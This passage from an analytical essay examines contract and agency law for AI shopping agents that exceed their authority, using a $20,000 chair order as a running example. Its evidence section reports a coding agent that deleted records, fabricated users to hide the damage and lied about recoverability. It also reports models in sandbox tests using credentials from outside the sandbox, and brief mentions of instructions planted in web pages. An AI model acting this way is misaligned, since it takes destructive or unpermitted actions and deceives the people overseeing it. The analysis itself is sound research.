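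Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had already used the term for developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may also serve. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape an agent's behavior, which does not fit a two-party relationship.

In the chair order, the company typed a one-sentence instruction. The developer may have trained the agent to finish purchases without asking questions, because users found the questions annoying. If so, both choices helped cause the $20,000 order, but a court that asks only what the company authorized will consider only the company's instruction.

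Calling the developer a full principal would go too far. A principal can be a party to the contract even if the seller does not know it exists, so the developer might become the buyer of $20,000 worth of office chairs. Narrower duties would make more sense, such as a duty to disclose any influence on what the agent buys and to pay for losses caused by undisclosed influence. In the case of the $1,900 chairs, which the agent chose because of a commission, the company could then claim its $200 from the developer without first proving that the developer was the company's agent.

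Human agents are also trained by others, but a client who hires a broker can normally sue the brokerage firm. AI companies use their contract terms to avoid similar liability, so Lee's argument is stronger for AI agents than for human ones. But even if developers owed new duties, a claimant would have to prove that the developer's choices, rather than a vague instruction, caused the purchase. Developers hold most of the evidence needed to prove this.

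### Model terms for automated contracts

Businesses that trade regularly can settle many of these questions in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides terms for this purpose, drafted for the European Law Institute (ELI) in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The May 2026 version is a working draft that the institute has not approved. Buyers and suppliers could put the terms in a framework agreement, and online marketplaces could put them in their user rules.

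The basic term attributes to each side the legal effects of what its own system does. The parties then choose how to treat an "unexpected outcome". The draft offers three definitions: an action outside the limits in the contract, one that the parties could not reasonably have expected, or one that departs from limits that the user set under the contract. The choice matters a lot to the chair seller. The seller knows about a $2,000 order limit if the framework agreement itself sets it, but if the company can set the limit later in its own software, the seller may again depend on a number it cannot see.

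Applied to an unexpected order for $20,000 worth of chairs, the draft's four options work as follows:

| Option | Is the company bound? | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | Nothing |
| B | Yes, unless the seller agrees to release it | Object promptly and ask for a joint review |
| C | No, but it may choose to accept the order | Give prompt notice of its choice |
| D | Only if it fails to object in time | Object promptly |

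Option D seems best for most trade. It protects a company that notices the mistake, and it gives the seller an answer before prices have moved far. Option A gives the seller no such answer, and option B gives the company little more than a right to ask. The draft does not define "prompt", so the parties should add a deadline, such as one business day, and agree that the seller will not ship before then.

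Under another term, each side promises that its software's settings match the limits in the contract. If the company forgot to enter the $2,000 limit, the seller could claim damages for breach of that promise even if the order was not binding. This claim would partly replace the missing warranty of authority. Unless the provider also runs the marketplace, it is not a party to the agreement, and the terms divide the loss only between the buyer and the seller.

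### The Agentic Risk Standard

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose a way to make the agent's side pay without a lawsuit. Their Agentic Risk Standard is a set of rules for software that holds and releases money during an agent's job:

1. The user and the service that will do the job sign a record of the task, the fee, the deadlines and the test for success.
2. The user puts the fee in escrow, which means that a third party holds it until the job is finished.
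3. If the service also needs the user's own money, an underwriter, in effect an insurer, decides whether to cover that money. It quotes a premium and may require the service to put up collateral.
4. The system releases the money once the required people have approved.
5. The service does the job and submits evidence, such as a bank receipt.
6. An evaluator compares the result with the signed record. The service gets its fee if it succeeded, and otherwise the user gets the fee back.
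7. If the policy covers the failure, the user files a claim. The underwriter pays the loss up to an agreed limit, and the service may lose its collateral.

In the paper's example, a user wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The fee is $2, the premium is 20 cents and the collateral is $1. If the user declines the premium or the service refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if a person expressly accepts the whole risk.

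The chair company would release only $2,000, so an agent limited to that money could not spend $20,000. If the agent bought $1,900 worth of bar stools, the underwriter could compensate the company without reversing the sale. But the standard needs a test for success that an evaluator can apply, and "some office chairs" is no clearer in a signed record than it was in a prompt.

The price may be a bigger problem. In the paper's model, the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure is

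*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*,

where *p* is the true chance, *m* is the share of bad jobs that it misses and *f* is the share of good jobs that it wrongly flags. Suppose 2% of jobs fail, and the underwriter misses 10% of the bad ones and flags 5% of the good ones. Its estimate is

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%,

more than three times the true figure. If collateral covers a quarter of a $2,000 purchase and the underwriter adds 20% for costs and profit, the premium is about $121. With an accurate estimate and the same collateral, it would be $36. Few people would pay $121 to insure a $2,000 order for chairs.

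*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) tests the standard in a simulation of 5,000 jobs. The simulation is deliberately simple and is not meant to match real failure rates. The paper acknowledges that the real bottleneck will be pricing agents' risks accurately.

Failures may also happen all at once. An underwriter that covers 10,000 purchases of $2,000, each with a 1% chance of total loss, expects to pay $200,000. If a faulty update makes 30% of them fail in the same week, it owes $6 million. Clyde & Co warn insurers about this kind of accumulation, because thousands of customers may depend on one model.

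Ordinary insurance faces the same difficulty. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends that insurers reward customers who adopt robust safety standards for their agents, and that policies state clearly what they cover and what triggers a payment. If a policy covered "unauthorized purchases" without defining the term, the company and its insurer would be left to argue about whether the bar stool purchase qualified.

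## Whether reversal gives developers a reason to build agents that keep within authority

Providers' terms exclude most claims over an agent's mistakes, and sellers have trouble suing a company they have no contract with. Developers might still have a reason to build careful agents if users could cancel unauthorized orders. The argument has three steps:

1. If users can cancel, sellers lose money when an agent overreaches, meaning that it exceeds its authority.
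2. Sellers therefore demand proof of an agent's authority, or refuse orders from agents that overreach often.
3. Users do not want an agent that shops refuse, so developers invest in restraint.

All three steps are plausible, but each depends on conditions that many real purchases do not meet.

### Whether sellers lose when agents overreach

The chair seller makes $5,000 if the $20,000 order stands and loses $3,000 if the company returns the chairs. Suppose users return a share *q* of such orders. The seller's average result is

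(1 − *q*) × $5,000 − *q* × $3,000 = $5,000 − $8,000*q*,

which is negative only if *q* is above 62.5%. If half of the users return the chairs, the seller still makes $1,000 on average from each oversized order and has no reason to complain about the agents that place them.

Most companies would notice $20,000 worth of chairs, but many people will not pursue a small overcharge, and some overreach goes unnoticed. Riedl and Desai point out that a user whose agent favors a particular seller may not know that a lower offer existed. The buyer whose agent chose the $1,900 chairs because of a commission would therefore have no reason to cancel. A developer that worried only about cancellations would fix the errors users notice and could leave hidden ones like this unfixed.

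Better software may make cancelling more common. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to use contracts and courts themselves, for example to demand a refund when a company does not deliver data they have bought. If a program can check every bank statement and file a dispute at almost no cost, users will reverse many small purchases they now ignore. The same program could also file disputes without merit, and sellers would then lose money on purchases by careful agents too.

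### Whether sellers turn agents away

A seller can refuse careless agents only if it can recognize them. Visits by AI browsers often look like visits by people, and Perplexity declined to label its assistant's visits to Amazon. A seller that can't tell its customers apart can only check every large order or raise prices for everyone, so it treats a careful developer's customers the same as a careless developer's.

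Labels would not help a small shop identify the agents that exceed their authority most often. Suppose a furniture shop gets 50 orders a year from one brand of agent. If the agent exceeds its authority in 1% of orders, the shop sees one such order every two years on average, and if the rate is 0.2%, one every ten years. The shop would need decades to learn which rate applied, whereas a large marketplace or a card network could find out in days.

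Even a shop that knew the rates would usually keep selling. At the chair seller's profit margin, a normal $2,000 order earns $500. If an agent overreaches in a share *p* of its orders and users return all of the oversized ones, the shop's average profit per order is

(1 − *p*) × $500 − *p* × $3,000.

At a rate of 1%, this is $465. It stays positive until *p* reaches one in seven, about 14%. The shop would accept a worse agent if it hoped some users would keep the chairs, and it would be stricter if customers whose agents it refused came back and placed the orders themselves.

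Rasmusen (2004), in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, an economic study of human agents, expects some sellers to react this way. A seller that bears the cost of agents' mistakes may refuse to deal with agents in doubtful circumstances and insist on speaking to the principal. Desai and Riedl go further and warn that third parties could never rely on agents if principals could keep good deals and disavow bad ones. The figures above suggest that an ordinary shop would tolerate a great deal before refusing to deal with agents.

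A shop is more likely to protect itself with an inexpensive precaution, such as emailing the customer to confirm any order above $10,000 before shipping it. This prevents most of the waste, but it also gives the developer less reason to keep the agent within its authority, because nobody loses money when the agent exceeds it.

A demand for proof would affect developers more directly, because an agent that cannot produce a signed mandate could not buy from a shop that insists on one. But a small shop will lose customers if it asks for mandates and its competitors don't. Large firms have more power. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse altogether, and Visa requires companies that let users pay through agents to enforce the users' limits. The second step of the argument therefore fits a few big platforms and payment networks much better than it fits furniture shops. Those firms also have their own interests.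 Amazon has a buying agent, so it might turn away a rival's agent however careful that agent is.

### How much of the loss reaches the developer

Suppose a better design, such as an extra check before payment, would cut overreach from 1% of orders to 0.2%. That is eight fewer oversized orders in every thousand. If such orders bind the user, who loses $15,000 on each, the better design saves the user

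0.008 × $15,000 = $120 per order.

If users return the chairs instead, it saves the seller

0.008 × $3,000 = $24 per order.

The developer gains only a share *s* of the saving, indirectly, by not losing customers, being blocked by shops, or having to pay damages. The better design is therefore worth $120*s* to the developer under the binding rule and $24*s* under the reversal rule. For the incentive to be equally strong under both rules, the share would have to be five times as large under the reversal rule.

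The table assumes that the better design costs the developer $5 per order and that *s* is 10% under both rules. Waste is the combined loss to the user and the seller, plus the $5 if the developer spends it.

| Per order | The order binds the user | The user returns the chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Waste with the old design | $100 | $30 |
| Waste with the better design | $20 + $5 = $25 | $6 + $5 = $11 |
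| What the better design is worth to the developer | $12 | $2.40 |
| Does the developer spend the $5? | Yes | No |
| Actual waste | $25 | $30 |

In this example, the right to return the chairs makes each error much cheaper but increases total waste, because the developer no longer has enough reason to prevent errors. The best outcome, $11, requires a developer that improves its agent even though users can return the chairs. For that, *s* would have to be above

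$5 ÷ $24 ≈ 21%.

Which rule wastes less depends on the price of the better design. Holding users to their orders wastes less only if the design costs between $2.40 and $10 per order. Below $2.40, the developer pays for the design under either rule, and reversal wastes less. Above $12, the developer doesn't pay for it under either rule, and reversal wastes less by $30 to $100.

The $120 also overstates what society gains from better design under the binding rule. Eight fewer errors per thousand orders reduce waste by $80 per order, and the other $40 is profit that sellers would have made on unwanted chairs. A developer that had to bear the user's whole loss might therefore spend too much on prevention, but this is unlikely under current terms of service.

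The share also probably differs between the two rules. When an order binds the user, the developer's own customer loses money and can complain, leave a bad review or switch providers. A customer who gets a full refund has much less reason to do so. The seller then bears the loss, but sellers usually have no dealings with the developer, and only one as large as Amazon can put pressure on the developer.

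So reversal reduces the waste from each error but may weaken developers' incentive to prevent errors, unless they bear the remaining loss. If the developer had to pay the seller's $3,000 every time, the better design would be worth the full $24 to it, and it would spend the $5. A warranty of authority limited to spending caps that the software could have enforced would have roughly this effect, as would an underwriter that charged higher premiums for careless agents. Courts may find it hard to shift the loss to developers without new legislation. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarizes Lee's account of "shadow principals", on which courts have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on developers.

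Cancelling an order for too many chairs before they ship costs almost nothing, so it gives the developer no reason to keep the agent within its authority. This hardly matters for purchases, because the error does almost no harm. But the same agent may also have access to the company's files, and weak checks that are harmless for orders could let it delete those files. Developers of such agents need some other reason to build strong checks.

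### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

Rasmusen mainly asks which party could have avoided an agent's mistake at the lowest cost. Economists call this party the least-cost avoider. If the law makes the least-cost avoider bear the loss, that party has a reason to prevent the mistake whenever prevention is worthwhile.

In Rasmusen's model, the chance of a mistake depends on how much care the principal and the third party take. The third party has no reason to be careful if every contract binds the principal, and the principal has none if a mistake always frees it. Splitting the loss gives both some reason to be careful, but not enough, since each bears only part of the harm its carelessness causes. A court can do better by looking at how careful each side was, as courts do in accident cases.

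Businesses can usually replace a bad rule of contract law with a term of their own. This works poorly when an untrustworthy agent makes the contract, because that agent also negotiates the terms. For example, the chair company's agent could accept a clause that makes every order final and then order ten times too many chairs.

Rasmusen thinks that the principal can usually prevent mistakes most cheaply, because it chooses, instructs and supervises the agent and can spread the cost of testing the agent over many transactions. A grocer who lets a manager order fruit knows that some orders will be wrong, and in that sense has accepted them in advance. The same is true of a company that buys supplies through software with a known error rate.

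The third party's one advantage is that it is present when the agent makes the deal. In one of Rasmusen's examples, a shop lists a refrigerator at $400 and an agent offers $700 for slightly faster delivery. The shop knows that it is dealing with an agent and that the buyer would not pay an extra $300 for speed, so the buyer should not have to honor the deal. If the agent had offered $450, the shop would have had little reason to suspect anything, and the buyer should have to pay. Users would thus bear the loss from their agents' errors unless the errors were obvious to the seller. In *Contracts Formed by Software*, Ooi uses the law of mistake to draw a similar line, arguing that what software communicates should bind its user unless the other side knows of the mistake.

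Sellers have even less reason for suspicion if they do not know they are dealing with an agent. In *Watteau v Fenwick*, an English case from 1892, the manager of a beerhouse, Humble, had his own name over the door. The brewers who owned the business had forbidden him to buy cigars, but he bought them on credit from a seller who thought Humble was the owner. The court made the brewers pay. Rasmusen defends the result because the brewers could control Humble far more easily than the seller, who had never heard of them, could. A shop that receives an agent's order through an ordinary browser is in much the same position as the cigar seller.

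On this reasoning, the company should probably pay for the $20,000 order, because a large order at list prices is not obviously wrong and a card limit would have prevented it.

Technology can change who the cheapest avoider is. Rasmusen discusses a 1983 Pennsylvania case in which a lawyer settled a client's claim without permission, forged the client's signature and kept the $7,000. A lower court thought the other side should have checked the lawyer's authority, for instance by comparing signatures or requiring a notary. The appeals court called such checks impractical. But a seller's software can check a signed mandate in less than a second, so once mandates are common, sellers will be the cheapest avoiders of many errors that users now have to prevent.

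Rasmusen sets aside cases in which the agent can pay for its mistakes, because human agents are often too poor or have disappeared. AI agents differ most from human agents on this point. An AI agent has no money either, but the company that built it may have plenty, and that company can reduce errors for every user at once. If a better check costs the developer $1 million to build and the agent places 10 million orders, the check costs 10 cents per order. A customer that spends $500 testing the agent before using it for 50 orders pays $10 per order and still cannot change how the agent works. When many users share an error, the developer, whom Rasmusen's model leaves out, can therefore usually prevent it most cheaply.

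In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Chopra and White also consider who can best avoid an error. They distinguish mistakes in the instructions, mistakes that someone else induces, and malfunctions. These categories are useful for analyzing the chair order because a different party can avoid each kind of mistake at the lowest cost.

| What went wrong | Who can usually prevent it most cheaply | What happens if the user can always cancel |
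|---|---|---|
| The company typed "some office chairs" and set no limit | The user | Users have less reason to give clear instructions |
| The agent ignored a limit on its settings page | The developer | The seller bears a loss it could not prevent |
| The seller hid an instruction on its page | The seller | The seller no longer profits from the trick |
| An outsider planted an instruction in a review on the page | The seller and the developer | The seller has a reason to screen its reviews |

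The main argument against a general right to cancel is that it could make users careless. If a company can return whatever its agent orders for free, it has little reason to limit the agent's authority. A user who knows about an unauthorized order might also wait to see how prices move before deciding whether to cancel. A court could discourage both by holding users to an order if they had an easy way to set a limit and did not use it, or if they knew of the order and delayed objecting.

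The best argument for a right to cancel is that it discourages sellers from exploiting agents. Under the binding rule, the chair seller earns $5,000 every time an agent orders $20,000 worth of chairs by mistake, so it gains from page text that confuses agents, even if nobody can prove it meant to confuse them. If companies cancel and return the chairs, each such order costs the seller $3,000 instead. Lawyers can then spend less time arguing about whether a sentence was meant to advertise the chairs or to mislead agents.

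Some developers are too poor for liability to affect them much. Suppose a start-up with $300,000 in assets releases a faulty update, and its agents place 1,000 oversized orders that each cost the seller $3,000. The start-up owes $3 million but can pay only $300,000, so the other $2.7 million gives it no extra reason to test its updates. A card network or marketplace could solve this by requiring developers to buy insurance or post collateral before their agents can make purchases. That would keep out some small companies with good products, so the amount required should depend on how much their agents can spend.

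The law could also make the right to cancel depend on the agent's design, as Stern and Greenwood's broad reading of section 10(2) of UETA would. But if a provider left out a confirmation step, the seller would bear the loss from a cancelled sale, and a provider that added one would take away its own customers' right to cancel. The rule works much better if a shop supplies the agent, because the shop that loses the sale can also add the confirmation step.

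### Kolt's doubts about incentives and monitoring

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents will work on AI agents, which do not by default care about money, freedom or reputation. Developers could perhaps build an agent that valued its own wealth, but Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, points out that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent.

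This objection is about the software's motives, so it does not defeat the argument about developers. A company that loses money when its agents exceed their authority will respond to that loss, even though the agents do not care about it.

Kolt's more serious point is that AI agents often cause harm because they are not good enough at the task, whereas human agents often do so because they put themselves first. An AI customer service agent may give the wrong policy because it has met an unfamiliar case. A developer that does not know how to make its agent interpret "some office chairs" correctly will not learn how from a larger penalty. In the numerical example, this would mean that no developer could achieve an overreach rate of 0.2% by spending $5 an order.

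Liability should therefore work best where a simple fix exists outside the AI model. A hard spending cap stops a $20,000 payment even if the model has misunderstood the task. No such fix exists for an unauthorized purchase of bar stools that cost less than the cap, and a developer that had to pay for every purchase of that kind might make its agent ask for approval of everything.

Monitoring has problems too. Agents may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. Kolt cites a law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price on the difficulty of asking people to supervise systems meant to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the supervising, but they can fail in the same ways, and people who trusted them might check even less. Monitoring only finds problems, so someone still has to act on them.

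Kolt notes that software can record its actions in detail and that researchers can run experiments on it that they could never run on employees. For example, a developer can give its agent 10,000 practice orders overnight and count how many exceed the limit on its authority. Developers can therefore measure the risk better than users or sellers can, which is a good reason to put more of the loss on them.

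Kolt would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it. A large developer often meets both criteria. Kolt also sees two ways liability could backfire. Under agency law, a principal with less control over an agent is less likely to be liable for harm the agent causes, so a company could escape liability by leaving its agents uncontrolled. A stricter standard for specialized agents could lead large companies to stop offering them, which would leave the work to poorer companies with less reliable products. For purchases, the law could avoid the second problem by applying the same standard to any software that places orders, whether its developer sells it as a shopping agent or as a general assistant.

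### Agents designed to obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more direct approach, in which the law would impose duties on AI agents themselves and require developers to design agents that rigorously obey those duties. An agent would still serve its user but would refuse to do anything illegal on the user's behalf. The proposal focuses on high-stakes uses, especially in government, and on laws such as those at the core of constitutional and criminal law.

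Earlier scholars often assumed that programmers would have to translate each legal rule into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary because AI models can already read laws in ordinary language and reason about them with some reliability. They see their proposal as a supplement to liability, most useful where liability is weak, such as where legal immunity protects the government and its officials.

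The laws that most concern O'Keefe and colleagues would not have stopped the $20,000 order, because ordering too many chairs is not a crime. But § 8.09 of the Restatement requires agents to act only within their actual authority, and a legislature could impose a similar duty on software. An agent designed to obey that duty would stop at $2,000 or ask for approval, rather than exceed the limit to finish its task. The duty would be less effective if the agent had misunderstood its instructions, because it would treat the unauthorized order as permitted.

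The approach seems most valuable for promises that courts will not enforce, such as the assurance in *Merrill* that reseeded wheat was insurable. An AI agent that reliably followed the published regulation would warn farmers before they planted. But it would have to follow far more than criminal and constitutional law, and thousands of pages of farming regulations are harder to apply than a ban on theft.

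Somebody must also make developers build such agents. A legal requirement needs inspections or penalties, which again raises the difficulty of making developers pay for their agents' errors. Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* raises the more distant problem that existing law was not written for superintelligent agents, which may help shape the rules that govern them. A $2,000 spending limit does not raise that problem, and a developer can enforce it today without teaching its agent any law.

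### Evidence on overreach

The most relevant evidence for purchases is the mobile phone experiment that Gilbert + Tobin describes. Its overspending rate of about 10% is ten times the 1% assumed above, though most overpayments were presumably much smaller than $18,000. The experiment does not measure how often agents overspend in real shops, where card limits and confirmation pages stop some errors.

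Other evidence comes from outside shopping. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* describes an investor who used a coding agent from the software company Replit. He set limits and wrote the important ones in capital letters. The agent worked well enough for eight days, but on the ninth it deleted 1,206 records about executives and invented 4,000 fake users to hide the damage. It also falsely told him that nobody could recover the data. Had he believed it, he would have treated a reversible act as irreversible. The incident shows that written limits can fail, but a single case can't establish how often they do.

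Anthropic has published rates, but for a different kind of overreach. Its researchers placed AI models in a sandbox, a closed test environment, which they had deliberately weakened so that the models could get out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The rate was 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model.

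The fall, which is larger than the four-fifths reduction in the chair example, suggests that a developer can greatly reduce one kind of overreach between versions. But using a password found outside a sandbox is different from placing an order, and the rate in a test built to tempt the model may be very different from the rate in an office. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

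The fall also does not show that contract rules caused the improvement. No seller lost money in these tests, and no change in the law on cancelling orders explains why one version did so much better than another. Anthropic had several other reasons to fix the problem: business customers will not give their passwords to software that misuses them, a security incident would damage its reputation, and the company presents safety as one of its main aims. Better training methods may also have made restraint easier to achieve. The result does not establish that developers improve their agents without much liability, either. Anthropic's consumer terms exclude most damages, but nobody knows whether it would have acted sooner if it had faced larger claims.

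No empirical study appears to have measured how rules on liability or cancellation affect the design of AI agents, so arguments about whether reversal puts pressure on developers rest on theory and on analogy with human agents. American Express and Visa treat agents' errors differently, but comparing them would not settle the question, because a developer whose agent works with both cards is unlikely to build a separate version for each.

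A change in who pays would provide a better test. If a card network began charging providers $3,000 whenever a customer returned an oversized order, researchers could give the same shopping tasks to agents before and after the change, and to agents from providers the fee did not cover. About 1,500 orders in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall in overreach from 1% to 0.2% of orders. Researchers would also have to record how often the agents refused a task or asked for approval, because a provider could avoid the fee by selling an agent that hardly ever bought anything.
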